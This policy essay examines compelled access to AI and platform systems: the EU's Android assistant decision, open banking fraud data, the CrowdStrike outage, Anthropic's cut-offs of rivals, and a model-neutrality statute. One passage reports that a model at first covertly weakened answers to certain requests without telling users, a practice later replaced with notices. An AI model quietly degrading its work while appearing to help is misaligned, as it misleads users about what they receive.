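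Gemini can already fail in all of these ways. The mandate adds more developers, some with fewer security staff than Google, and creates an opening for criminals who present malicious software as an assistant. The safeguards must therefore keep out dishonest applicants and hold honest ones to a reasonable standard.

### Google as certifier of its competitors

The decision lets Google reserve five "restricted features" for certified assistants, but Google may not attach commercial conditions to them. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, consult other firms and the Commission on them, and publish final terms by 1 May. From that day it must accept applications, and each applicant must get an answer within four weeks. Either Google or an independent certifier can assess an assistant.

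The published measures outline the conditions Google may set for rival assistants, and Wolters Kluwer lists several of them. An assistant should have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act autonomously on a user's wishes, and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer should keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists attack.

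The condition about reasoning is odd as a safety measure. An assistant that only follows fixed routines might be able to do less damage than one that plans for itself, yet it might not qualify. Services other than AI assistants can apply through a separate process, which may solve the problem for some of them. The condition on hardening has a clearer purpose, but the industry has no agreed test for it. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that the European standards body ETSI published its baseline security standard for AI only in December 2025, and that it does not yet cover threats specific to agents.

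Wolters Kluwer's main criticism is that Google now certifies its own competitors. The five restricted features are nearly the same ones a rival most needs to match Gemini, since they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Google defines the conditions in detail, approves the independent certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. The measures also do not specify how strong the evidence of harm must be before Google suspends an assistant. Wolters Kluwer compares this power to Google's existing tools for remotely disabling Android apps, which have wrongly flagged harmless apps.

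The four-week limit should stop Google from holding up a rival indefinitely, but it is less useful for safety. Four weeks may be enough to examine an assistant's permissions and its developer's procedures, and to try known attacks on it. But the developer can replace the model behind the assistant at any time without changing the app on the phone, and the new model may fail in ways the old one did not, so certification would need regular retesting.

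Outsiders will also see less of the process than the Commission first proposed. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its compliance reports, including monthly ones. The final decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, and Google must supply public versions of the others only if the Commission requests them. The decision also relaxes some technical instructions. For example, the draft required Google to provide particular APIs for wake words, while the final text requires only that rivals be able to do certain things. This leaves Google's engineers free to design a more secure connection, but it also makes a poor one harder to detect. A rival can test a documented API and complain if it does not work, but the Commission may have to run its own experiments to judge whether a rival gets the same results as Gemini.

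Under Part 68, AT&T did not decide which competing telephones were safe, and the EU could have set up a similar system for assistants. That would have removed Google's conflict of interest, but the Commission would have needed staff able to test AI agents, and Google knows more about attacks on Android than any regulator does. Certifiers chosen without Google's involvement might be a reasonable compromise if Google had to share what it knows about new threats.

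### Why Apple received less discretion

In March 2025 the Commission adopted its first specification decisions under the Act, both addressed to Apple. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one covered nine iOS connectivity features, including the display of notifications on other companies' smartwatches. The Commission refused to let Apple choose who could use these features. According to Wolters Kluwer, it held that Article 6(7) does not allow a gatekeeper to judge applicants one by one. A gatekeeper could not reject other firms simply because it did not trust them, since no outsider could verify that judgement. The Commission also concluded that EU legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access and rejected both, leaving integrity as the only ground.

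The Android decision is hard to reconcile with this. Google may now assess applicants individually, on grounds that expressly include security and privacy. Some of the conditions concern whether the developer is reputable, which is close to a test of whether Google trusts the developer. Wolters Kluwer calls this a "blatant contradiction". The explanation it considers more likely is that the Commission now sees the risks of AI agents as different in kind from those of connected devices.

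There is a good case for treating AI assistants differently from smartwatches. A badly made smartwatch might expose a login code in a notification, but an assistant with screen automation could read the code, log in and make a payment. A measure that would be excessive for the watch might therefore be strictly necessary for the assistant. This does not fully answer the legal objection, because if legislators did rule out security and privacy as grounds for refusal, a larger security risk does not restore them. The Commission could reply that a hijacked assistant that changes the phone's settings compromises the integrity of the operating system. That argument is strong for system integration and screen automation, but weaker for an assistant that only reads and leaks stored data.

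The legal basis for the safeguards is therefore uncertain, and an assistant developer that failed certification could cite the Commission's own reasoning in the Apple case against it.

### Google's objections and its appeal

Google objects that the safeguards are too weak. In its first response to the July decisions, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google argued that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the decision would give outside apps sensitive permissions without that check. Some manufacturers do build rival assistants into their phones after vetting the developers. But under that system a rival needs a deal with each manufacturer, and users can't give the same access to an assistant without one.

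One of Kleidermacher and Liderman's more specific complaints is that ambient data is not a restricted feature, so Google would have to let apps it had not vetted use the microphone, camera and screen continuously in the background. This looks like a real gap, because the Commission allows certification for context-aware intelligence, which draws on much the same information, but not for the raw stream. The Commission says rivals get this access under the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google. How easily users could notice a malicious app would then depend on what Android shows them when Google's own services are listening. If those notices are faint or absent, Google could make them clearer for all services, including its own.

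Google also objects that users must have a way to bypass certification and grant any app even screen automation. The Commission's published summary does not describe such a mechanism, though it promises that users can always consent to any feature for the assistants they choose. A bypass would protect a small developer whom Google had unfairly rejected. It would also help fraudsters, who often persuade victims to change their own phone settings. This seems the most serious of Google's objections, because certification does little good if a caller posing as the victim's bank can persuade the victim to bypass it. A compromise might be to let users override a refusal only after a delay, which would give victims time to reconsider.

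Their complaint about independent certifiers is less convincing. They write that these bodies could give apps access without any oversight by Google or phone makers, and that Google must keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. But according to Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures, Google approves the certifiers and can suspend assistants or revoke their certificates. It seems to lose only a veto over each new assistant that an approved certifier has passed.

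Much of the rest of the post is statistics on fraud, such as $442 billion lost to scams in one year. These show that phones attract criminals, but not how much the mandate would add to the fraud. Twelve outside experts signed the post to support its call for closer consultation with security specialists. Several work for companies that test or certify products and might gain business from stricter checks, but they also know the subject well.

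One of those companies, the testing firm DEKRA, sees a conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to minimize a product's exposure to attack. The Commission replies that this law and the EU's data protection rules continue to apply. But most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties are due to take effect only in December 2027, four months after Google has to open most of the features.

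Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26 and had recorded no further step by early December. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's argument that Android is already open to other services. Google also appealed against the separate decision on search data. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google based both appeals on weaker privacy safeguards and new security risks. Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026) shows that the warning of "irreversible harm" concerns search data. The warning is more persuasive for search data than for Android, because Google can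 cut off an assistant but can't retrieve search records once it has shared them. The Commission addresses this by requiring Google to anonymise the records and assess each recipient for serious security risks before sharing anything.

An appeal does not suspend a decision of this kind unless the court orders a suspension, so Google has to keep preparing for 2027. Until Google opens the features, nobody can observe how the mandate affects safety. After that, the most useful evidence would be how often certified assistants cause harm compared with Gemini, and how much fraud involves uncertified assistants that users chose to allow. Google will hold most of that information, which is another reason to regret the cut in public reporting.

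### Messaging services and chatbots on WhatsApp

Article 7 of the Act is a horizontal mandate that requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to connect, free of charge, with smaller services that ask. The requirement first covers messages and files between two people, then group chats two years after the Commission designates the service, and voice and video calls after four years. The gatekeeper must preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which ensures that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. It may also take justified measures to protect the "integrity, security and privacy" of its service. Article 6(7) mentions only integrity, which supports the Commission's narrow reading of that article in the Apple case.

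Few companies have taken up the offer. The Commission designated Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023. In November 2025 Meta announced WhatsApp's first connections in Europe, to two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket. WhatsApp users have to opt in to exchange messages with either. Signal and Threema, which compete with WhatsApp on privacy, had declined to connect because they thought it would weaken the protection they offer. The requirement shows that a law can make encryption a condition of interoperability, but there are too few connections to show much about whether the encryption would hold up across many firms of varying competence.

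Article 7 covers messages between people, so it does not help a company that wants to offer its chatbot inside WhatsApp. Several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had offered theirs through WhatsApp's tools for businesses. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for those tools to exclude general-purpose chatbots, effective January 2026 for companies already using them. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for businesses to serve their customers.

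Competition authorities treated this as a possible abuse of Meta's dominance. In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the Commission opened an antitrust investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area. Both acted under ordinary competition law. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp. The episode weakens Bruegel's argument a little, since it shows that antitrust authorities can restore access within months when they use interim orders. The episode is less informative about safety, because Meta's stated concern was the load on its systems, and a chatbot inside WhatsApp can reach its users without gaining control of their phones.

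### Whether the Act could reach the chatbots themselves

The Act applies to only ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. At the end of 2025, the European Commission was supervising 23 services run by seven companies designated as gatekeepers. The April 2026 review left generative AI off the list, so ChatGPT or Gemini can come under the Act only by fitting an existing category.

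The most likely category is "virtual assistants", which the Act defines as software that processes requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An assistant that orders food fits this definition well, but a chatbot that only answers questions fits it less easily. The list of Google's designated services that the Commission published on the day it adopted the Android decision includes no virtual assistant, so Gemini had not been designated as one by then. As AI companies add agents to their chatbots, more of their products will meet the definition, and the largest may also reach the Act's thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU.

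None of this compels a developer to hand over its frontier model. Rivals can use the Gemini Nano models because those models are part of Android and Google already offered them to outside developers. Designating an assistant would raise a harder question, because Article 6(7) also covers features that a gatekeeper controls through a designated virtual assistant. A rival might argue that the large model behind the assistant is one of those features. No court has ruled on this, and even if the argument succeeded, the rival could use the model but would not get its weights.

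## What followed when banks and Microsoft had to open their interfaces?

Unlike the Android decision, two older cases of opening systems to outside companies have already had observable results. European banks have had to give outside companies access to customers' accounts since 2018, and regulators publish figures on payment fraud. Microsoft promised in 2009 to give other makers of security software the same access to Windows that its own security products have, and in July 2024 a faulty update from one of those makers disabled about 8.5 million computers.

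### How an outside company reaches a bank account

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks to give two kinds of outside company access to a customer's account when the customer asks. One kind reads account data, for example to show balances from several banks in a single app. The other initiates payments, so that a customer can pay a shop straight from a bank account instead of by card. Neither needs a contract with the bank. PSD2 left the design of the connection largely to the industry. In the UK, a stricter 2017 order from the Competition and Markets Authority made the nine largest providers of current accounts adopt a common API standard and pay for a body to maintain it, now called Open Banking Limited.

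Before a company can connect to a bank, a financial regulator must authorise or register it, and it must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. The company identifies itself with a digital certificate. The customer consents to a particular payment or to the company reading particular accounts, and usually must also pass "strong customer authentication", which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the authentication code works only for the amount and payee the customer approved, so a thief who intercepts it can't send the money elsewhere.

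A company that initiates payments may not hold the customer's money or change the amount. A bank can shut out a particular company if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it must report this to its regulator.

If a customer reports an unauthorised payment, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud and tells the authorities. This applies even when an outside company initiated the payment. If that company was at fault, the bank can recover the money from it, and the company has to prove that its part of the transaction worked properly. Customers may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a lost or stolen card or device, and all of it if they were grossly negligent. This arrangement spares the customer from having to work out which firm failed. The insurance requirement also makes it more likely that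 a small company can pay what it owes.

### The practice that the mandate replaced

Companies were getting into bank accounts long before PSD2 by asking customers for their online banking passwords and logging in as them, a practice known as screen scraping. The payment service Sofort worked this way in Germany, as did budgeting apps in several countries. Banks could not easily tell these companies from customers or thieves. A company with the password could see every account and do almost anything the customer could, and the customer had to change the password to stop it. Many banks forbade customers to share passwords, but in 2016 Germany's competition authority found that German banks' rules against it unlawfully restricted competition.

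The open banking mandate should therefore be judged against password sharing. Unlike password sharing, open banking lets the bank identify the outside company, limits what that company can do and settles who pays for mistakes. It does add risk compared with giving outsiders no access to bank accounts.

This argument has two limits. Nobody kept good statistics on fraud from password sharing, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Also, many people who use open banking today never shared their password. For them, open banking replaced card payments or ordinary bank transfers, so a fair comparison would use the fraud rates of those payments.

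The change was also incomplete, because PSD2 let banks give outside companies access through the customer's login page instead of building a separate interface, provided the companies identified themselves.

### What the fraud figures can and cannot show

Use of open banking has grown quickly in the UK. In March 2025, 1 in 5 consumers and businesses used it, up from 1 in 17 four years earlier, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report*. Open Banking Limited counted 145 active outside providers. Delesalle and Davey's *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (2026) reports more than 18 million connections and over 40 million payments a month by June 2026. The number of people is lower than the number of connections because someone who uses several brands is counted more than once (Open Banking Limited, *Financial Crime within Open Banking Journeys*, 2025).

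The table shows fraud as a share of all payments. The first-half 2025 figures come from FF News' *Open Banking Fraud Remains Significantly Lower Than Industry Average*, and the full-year figures come from Delesalle and Davey.

| Measure | Open banking | Wider UK industry |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, by number of payments | 0.013% | 0.045% |
| First half of 2025, by value | 0.020% | 0.027% |
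| Full year 2025, by number of payments | 0.017% | 0.043% |
| Full year 2025, by value | 0.035% | 0.026% |
| Average fraudulent payment, full year 2025 | £785 | £266 |

Open banking looked safer on both measures at mid-year, but worse by value at the end of the year. Delesalle and Davey, who work for Open Banking Limited, suggest that people use it more for large payments, such as investments and transfers between accounts. That is plausible, but their industry figure is a poor comparison because it mixes bank transfers with online card purchases, which are usually smaller and attract a lot of fraud. The open banking figures also come from banks that handle only about 60% of these payments. A comparison with ordinary bank transfers of similar size and purpose would be more useful. Without it, the UK data rule out a disaster but do not show whether access made payments somewhat safer or somewhat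 riskier.

The European data are much broader but even less informative about access. *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (European Banking Authority and European Central Bank, 2025) covers nearly all of the European Economic Area. Fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The authorities do not report separately on payments that outside companies initiated, and they have full data only from 2022, four years after access began. PSD2 also introduced strong authentication, so even comparing fraud before and after the law would not isolate the effect of access.

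These data suggest that authentication helps. Within the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Bank transfers showed the reverse pattern, which the EBA and ECB attribute to exemptions that let banks skip the check for low-risk transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts. The card result is more persuasive because payments without strong authentication had more fraud even though firms had judged some of them low-risk. It does not show how opening access affected fraud.

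### Customers who approve the fraud themselves

Strong authentication does little to stop a criminal who persuades the customer to approve a payment. This kind of deception accounted for 74% of fraud by value in European bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. In UK open banking, it made up more than two thirds of reported fraud cases in early 2026. The overall fraud rate there was 0.024% by number, double the rate a year before.

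Delesalle and Davey describe a scam in which the victim gets a message about a suspicious purchase, with an offer of a refund and a link to a fake site. The site prompts the victim to connect a bank account through a licensed payment company. The victim believes they are agreeing to receive money but approves a payment to the criminal. The licensed company, the consent screen and the authentication may all have worked as designed.

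The refund rule is weak here too, because it covers only payments that the customer did not authorise. European customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. The EBA and ECB suspect that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave customers with too much of the loss. The UK has gone further by requiring banks, since October 2024, to reimburse most people tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost.

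The EU is now changing its payment rules. European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced an agreement in November 2025 on a new regulation and a third directive, and the final texts appeared on 23 April 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). According to PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026), victims of impersonation fraud will have a right to a refund, and providers at both ends of a transaction will have to monitor it and will be strictly liable if their monitoring fails. Banks will also have to build dedicated interfaces for outside companies, which should further reduce the use of login pages. Finologee, a software vendor, expected official publication in the second half of 2026 and says most of the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so banks would have to comply from 2028.

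Licensing has not made outside companies equally safe. Delesalle and Davey found that some had fraud rates well above average, and neither size nor type of product seemed to explain the difference. Fraud through one company sometimes rose at one bank and then appeared to move to another bank, although reporting delays might account for that. Banks want to exchange warnings with these companies sooner. In a pilot, payment companies sent the bank extra information about each payment, such as its purpose and whether they had a contract with the merchant. The information helped identify fraud and reduced false alarms, but sending it remains optional in most cases.

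### What Microsoft promised in 2009

Security software often runs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls everything else on the computer. A fault there can stop the whole machine, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

While preparing Windows Vista, Microsoft restricted outside access to the kernel of the 64-bit version. Symantec, then the largest antivirus company, complained to EU regulators. According to a 2006 news report quoted by Stratechery, Microsoft backed down and offered security companies technology to reach the kernel. Microsoft therefore began opening the kernel three years before the promise that people usually blame for that access.

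Microsoft (2009) promised to document the Windows APIs that its own security products used and to make them available to competing products. If publishing an API would create a security risk, Microsoft could instead give security companies access under a free licence. The promise did not mention the kernel, and it allowed Microsoft to end the whole undertaking from 16 December 2019, with a year's notice.

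Microsoft's interoperability promise was not quite a mandate. The company made it to settle competition concerns, but the European Commission treated it as informal, according to SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest*. Microsoft's commitments on web browsers, made the same day, were binding, and the Commission fined the company in 2013 for breaking them. A binding duty for Windows came much later, with the Digital Markets Act. The Commission designated Microsoft as a gatekeeper in September 2023, according to the company's compliance report.

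### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs inside the Windows kernel to watch for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file of new threat-detection data. A mismatch between the file and Falcon's code made Falcon try to read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. The outage grounded flights, stopped card payments and led hospitals to cancel operations (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*).

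Microsoft had tested and certified Falcon's kernel driver, but the faulty file was data that the driver read, so CrowdStrike could send it out without a new certification. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of Falcon, but it sent these data files to everyone at once. Microsoft was coordinating with more than 80 other security companies by 2017, according to *In Wake of Kaspersky Suit, Microsoft Explains Windows 10 Security Approach* (Mackie, 2017). That work concerned new releases of Windows, however, and the 2024 fault came from a CrowdStrike update.

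Microsoft blamed the global IT outage on the 2009 undertaking, arguing that it could not legally wall off Windows (Brussels Signal, *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage*, 2024). The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security and had never raised a concern about it, before or after the outage. *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says* (Crofts and Hirst, 2024) reports that the Commission still rejected the blame in September. it-daily's *Responsibility shifted* adds that Microsoft could have given security companies an interface outside the kernel, as most other modern operating systems do. Apple began moving security products out of the Mac's kernel in 2019.

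The Commission's reading of the undertaking is better. The undertaking required equal access, which Microsoft could have provided by moving its own security products out of the kernel along with everyone else's. Microsoft could also have required every company, including itself, to release updates gradually.

Still, the undertaking had some influence. Security companies want their software in the kernel because it can start earlier there, see more and resist malware that tries to switch it off. The undertaking ruled out Microsoft's easier option, excluding competitors from the kernel while keeping its own products there. Microsoft would have had to give up the kernel's advantages in its own products or build an interface good enough to replace them. The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity* (2024) is therefore right that public policy played some part, though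 Microsoft had 15 years to find a safer way to comply.

Excluding competitors would have created its own risk. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, warns that when many computers depend on the same software, one malfunction can spread widely. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike failure hit less than 1% of Windows computers. If nearly all Windows computers had relied on Microsoft's own security product, a similar mistake in that product could have done far more damage.

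Microsoft has since changed several of its practices. From April 2025 it required security companies in its partnership programme to release updates in stages and watch for faults. In July 2025 it began a private trial of an interface that lets their products run outside the kernel. It also built a tool that can repair computers remotely when they fail to start. CrowdStrike began to release its data files in stages and gave customers more control over them. All of these changes are compatible with equal access, which is further evidence that the undertaking did not prevent them.

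### Counterparts for frontier models

Open banking relies heavily on the customer's consent, which makes sense because the customer's own money and data are at stake. The same is true when someone lets a rival assistant read their phone or moves their chat history to another company. But selling model access to competitors would have to rely more on other safeguards, because a buyer could use the model to plan an attack on people who never consented.

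Licensing seems the easiest to copy. Financial regulators, not banks, decide which companies may connect, whereas under the Android decision Google certifies its own competitors. Companies that buy access to frontier models need no equivalent public licence, although some developers check the identity of certain customers. A regulator could require a licence for any firm that wanted compulsory access. The uneven fraud rates in the UK suggest that it should also keep monitoring firms after licensing them.

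Limited permissions and authentication suit AI agents better than they suit models. A user could approve an agent's purchase from one seller at one price, and the approval, like a payment code, would be invalid for anything else. A developer selling access to a model can't restrict it to harmless uses as precisely, and knowing who the customer is doesn't show how they will use the answers. The fake refund scam is also a warning about agents, which might present a harmful action as something the user wants.

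The refund rule works because payment fraud causes a definite loss that someone can repay. A similar rule could work for an assistant that orders the wrong goods or pays the wrong person. It would not work for a catastrophe, because no refund would be possible and even an insured company could not cover the losses.

Staged updates have the most direct counterpart in frontier AI. A developer that keeps its model behind an API can give a new version to a small share of users, look for problems and withdraw it if necessary. Under the Android decision, Google could perhaps release a new function to 1% of every assistant's users at once, instead of trying it in Gemini first. Staging would catch faults that soon appear in ordinary use, such as the one in CrowdStrike's update. It offers much less protection against someone who waits for the full release before misusing the model, and none once a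 developer has published the model's weights.

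## What would a duty to sell model access to rivals require?

Open banking and Microsoft's undertaking gave outside companies access to systems they did not run. A duty to sell model access would go further by requiring a developer to supply its main product to its competitors. The most detailed proposal for such a duty dates from January 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had cut off three companies' access in eight months.

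### Three companies that lost access to Claude

Windsurf sold an AI agent that writes and reviews software, and ran it on a Claude model by default. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), the press reported in early May 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said more bluntly, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Cognition then bought what was left of the company, and Windsurf later offered Claude again.

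MacCarthy's *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a Brookings commentary, covers the other two cases. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which was using Claude to help train and test its own model. xAI had access as a customer of Cursor, a coding tool company that was Anthropic's direct customer.

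The three largest sellers of model access all restrict how customers can use it to compete with them. Google's terms forbid developers to use its services to build competing models, and OpenAI's forbid them to use its models' output to do so. Anthropic's terms also bar customers from building "a competing product or service". MacCarthy points out that this could cover a legal or financial app if Anthropic sells one too.

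Anthropic cited capacity and competition, not safety, as its reasons for these cut-offs. It had also just begun selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, which gave it a commercial motive for cutting off Windsurf that it did not mention. A law against such cut-offs would have done little harm to safety, at least in the case of Windsurf, whose users were writing ordinary software. OpenAI and xAI are harder cases because they build frontier models themselves. A law could protect safety comparisons between developers without letting one developer use another's model to train its own.

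### Limits on using Fable 5 to build rival models

Anthropic did give a safety reason for its next restriction. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with limits on helping people develop frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or the infrastructure for large training runs. In the original wording, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic linked the limits to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. At first, according to Fortune (2026), the model would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

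Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologised within two days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, records the change in an entry dated 11 June: flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to a weaker Opus model and the user gets a notice, while programs that use the API get a refusal with a reason. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, and The Next Web (2026) also stressed that the restriction remained.

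In the system card, Anthropic explains the limits by saying it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is unsure how severe this risk is. It adds that its terms already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also cited national security, saying that foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their chips.

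The limits were still in place in the autumn. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists them alongside the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the company's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, attributes the same refusals only to the commercial terms on competing models, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them.

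Outsiders disagreed about the motive and about whether it matters. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called these limits the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story but accepted that the company was entitled to its other restrictions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suspected both competitive and safety motives but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons either way.

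There is some evidence for each motive. The stated concern is about developers with poor safeguards, but the filters examine the task, so they refuse careful and careless developers alike. Anthropic also planned to give vetted users access to capabilities it had blocked in biology, but its help page mentions no similar route for AI developers. Its own staff used the underlying model extensively before release, which is hard to reconcile with a worry about the overall pace of AI development. But the limits are narrow and leave most coding unaffected, including the coding apps that compete directly with Claude Code. A company interested only in revenue would have had good reason to block those apps.

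A regulator probably could not determine Anthropic's motive, but it could ask Anthropic to exempt developers who show that their safeguards are adequate. If Anthropic refused, its safety explanation would be much less convincing.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed nearly the reverse of Anthropic's policy. He suggested that whoever has the top model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. But rivals could use the model to catch up with the leader and then overtake it, so the frontier would probably still advance.

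### The text of the neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want developers to treat similar customers alike. They modelled their general rule on the law that governs US telephone companies. Their paper, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes a five-part sample statute.

| Part | Main effect |
|---|---|
| (a) General rule | Bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability or model version, including in favour of the developer's own businesses, investments and partners |
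| (b) Specific bans | Forbids bundling a model with unneeded products, favouring affiliates when computing capacity is short, charging customers for switching, and using an app's non-public business information to compete with it |
| (c) Transparency | Makes developers publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and on service quality |
| (d) Exceptions | Removes any duty to supply companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on federal sanctions, export-control or security lists; also deals with legal compliance and malicious activity |
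| (e) Definitions | Covers anyone who offers a foundation model, whatever their size |

The sample statute does not define "similarly situated", although most disputes would depend on what it means. Two customers might buy the same service in the same volume, but one protects its accounts well while the other lets strangers share passwords. If a regulator counts security as part of a customer's situation, the developer may treat them differently. If the regulator counts only volume and product, the developer has to argue that treating them differently was reasonable.

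The specific bans in part (b) have no reasonableness test, which could create legal problems for restricted releases. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, only to a few vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. If computing capacity ran short and Anthropic served these partners first, it might break the ban on favouring affiliates, because the statute counts partnerships as affiliations. The ban on using an app's business information is less of a problem for safety. It applies only when the developer's purpose is to compete, so a developer could still search its logs for signs of misuse.

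Part (c) would have required Anthropic to publish its original policy on Fable 5 somewhere easier to find than page 13 of a 319-page document, but not to tell users when the policy affected them. A developer could comply by posting a notice that it weakens some answers without telling the users who receive them. Requiring a notice with each refusal, as Anthropic now gives, would be a better rule for most purposes, though a developer might reasonably want an exception when investigating a suspected attacker.

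The exception for malicious activity has a drafting error. Part (d) opens with "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require" a developer to do any of the things it then lists. This wording works for the first item, providing access to a company that a foreign adversary controls, because a developer may refuse access that the law does not require. But the third item, paragraph (d)(3), is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" and to prevent or respond to security incidents. Combined with the opening words, this means only that developers don't have to protect against such activity, and it does not permit them to refuse a customer in order to do so.

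Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intended to permit this, since they write elsewhere that the rule should have exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A court might follow that intention, but a developer facing a lawsuit could not count on it. Congress could remove the doubt by providing that nothing in the law *prohibits* reasonable measures against malicious activity.

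Even with that correction, the exception would not cover some of the most important risks. A careless company that builds a dangerous model may be acting lawfully and without malice. Anthropic would have to defend its limits on Fable 5 under the general rule by arguing that they are reasonable.

The definitions are too broad. A "foundation model" is any component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which would include an email spam filter. Small developers would have the same duties as Google with fewer lawyers to help them comply, and some might serve a suspicious customer rather than risk a lawsuit. A size threshold would solve most of these problems.

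### Two refusals under the sample statute

Suppose a coding startup buys access to a model, and a rival of the model's developer agrees to acquire the startup. The developer then ends the startup's access, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented this. That seems right while the startup is still independent, because it uses the model as it did before and is in the same position as other coding startups. If the developer blamed a capacity shortage, a regulator could check whether it had also cut access for other customers of similar size.

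The answer is less clear once the sale closes, because the startup is then part of a company that trains frontier models. The developer could argue that this company might use the model's outputs to improve its own models. The sample statute has no rule on contract terms that forbid such use. A regulator could decide either way on a ban on training competing models, since it applies to every customer but affects only competitors. A sensible compromise would be to let the startup keep serving its users while the developer enforces the ban. The developer would need some way to check compliance, perhaps an audit of how the parent company uses the startup's account.

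Suppose a security company applies for access to a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The developer vets the company, cannot establish who owns it, and refuses. The company is not on any federal list, so the exception for foreign adversaries does not help the developer, and neither does (d)(3) as written. The developer has to show that the company differs from the customers it approved, or that its refusal was reasonable. It would probably win if it kept good records and applied the same standard to everyone, but it would probably lose, and deserve to, if it had approved a company it part-owned after a much lighter check.

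Whether a rival gets access while a dispute is pending may matter more than the final ruling. Ramzanali and Rajan do not specify how the duty would be enforced, but suggest that private companies might be able to sue. If a court ordered the developer to supply the coding startup until the case ended, the risk would be small. The same order for the security company could give an attacker months of access to a dangerous model. A statute could require developers to supply models already on general sale while a case is pending, but let them withhold restricted ones. It could also let the regulator examine the vetting evidence in private, because publishing it might show attackers how to pass the vetting.

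### Other tests for compelled access

Narechania and Sitaraman see neutrality rules as a second-best way to stop a company from favouring its own businesses. A regulator has to monitor prices and service quality or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. Structural separation, which bars a company from a related line of business, is easier to enforce. For example, a 1906 American law stopped railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply separation mainly between cloud computing and the layers above it.

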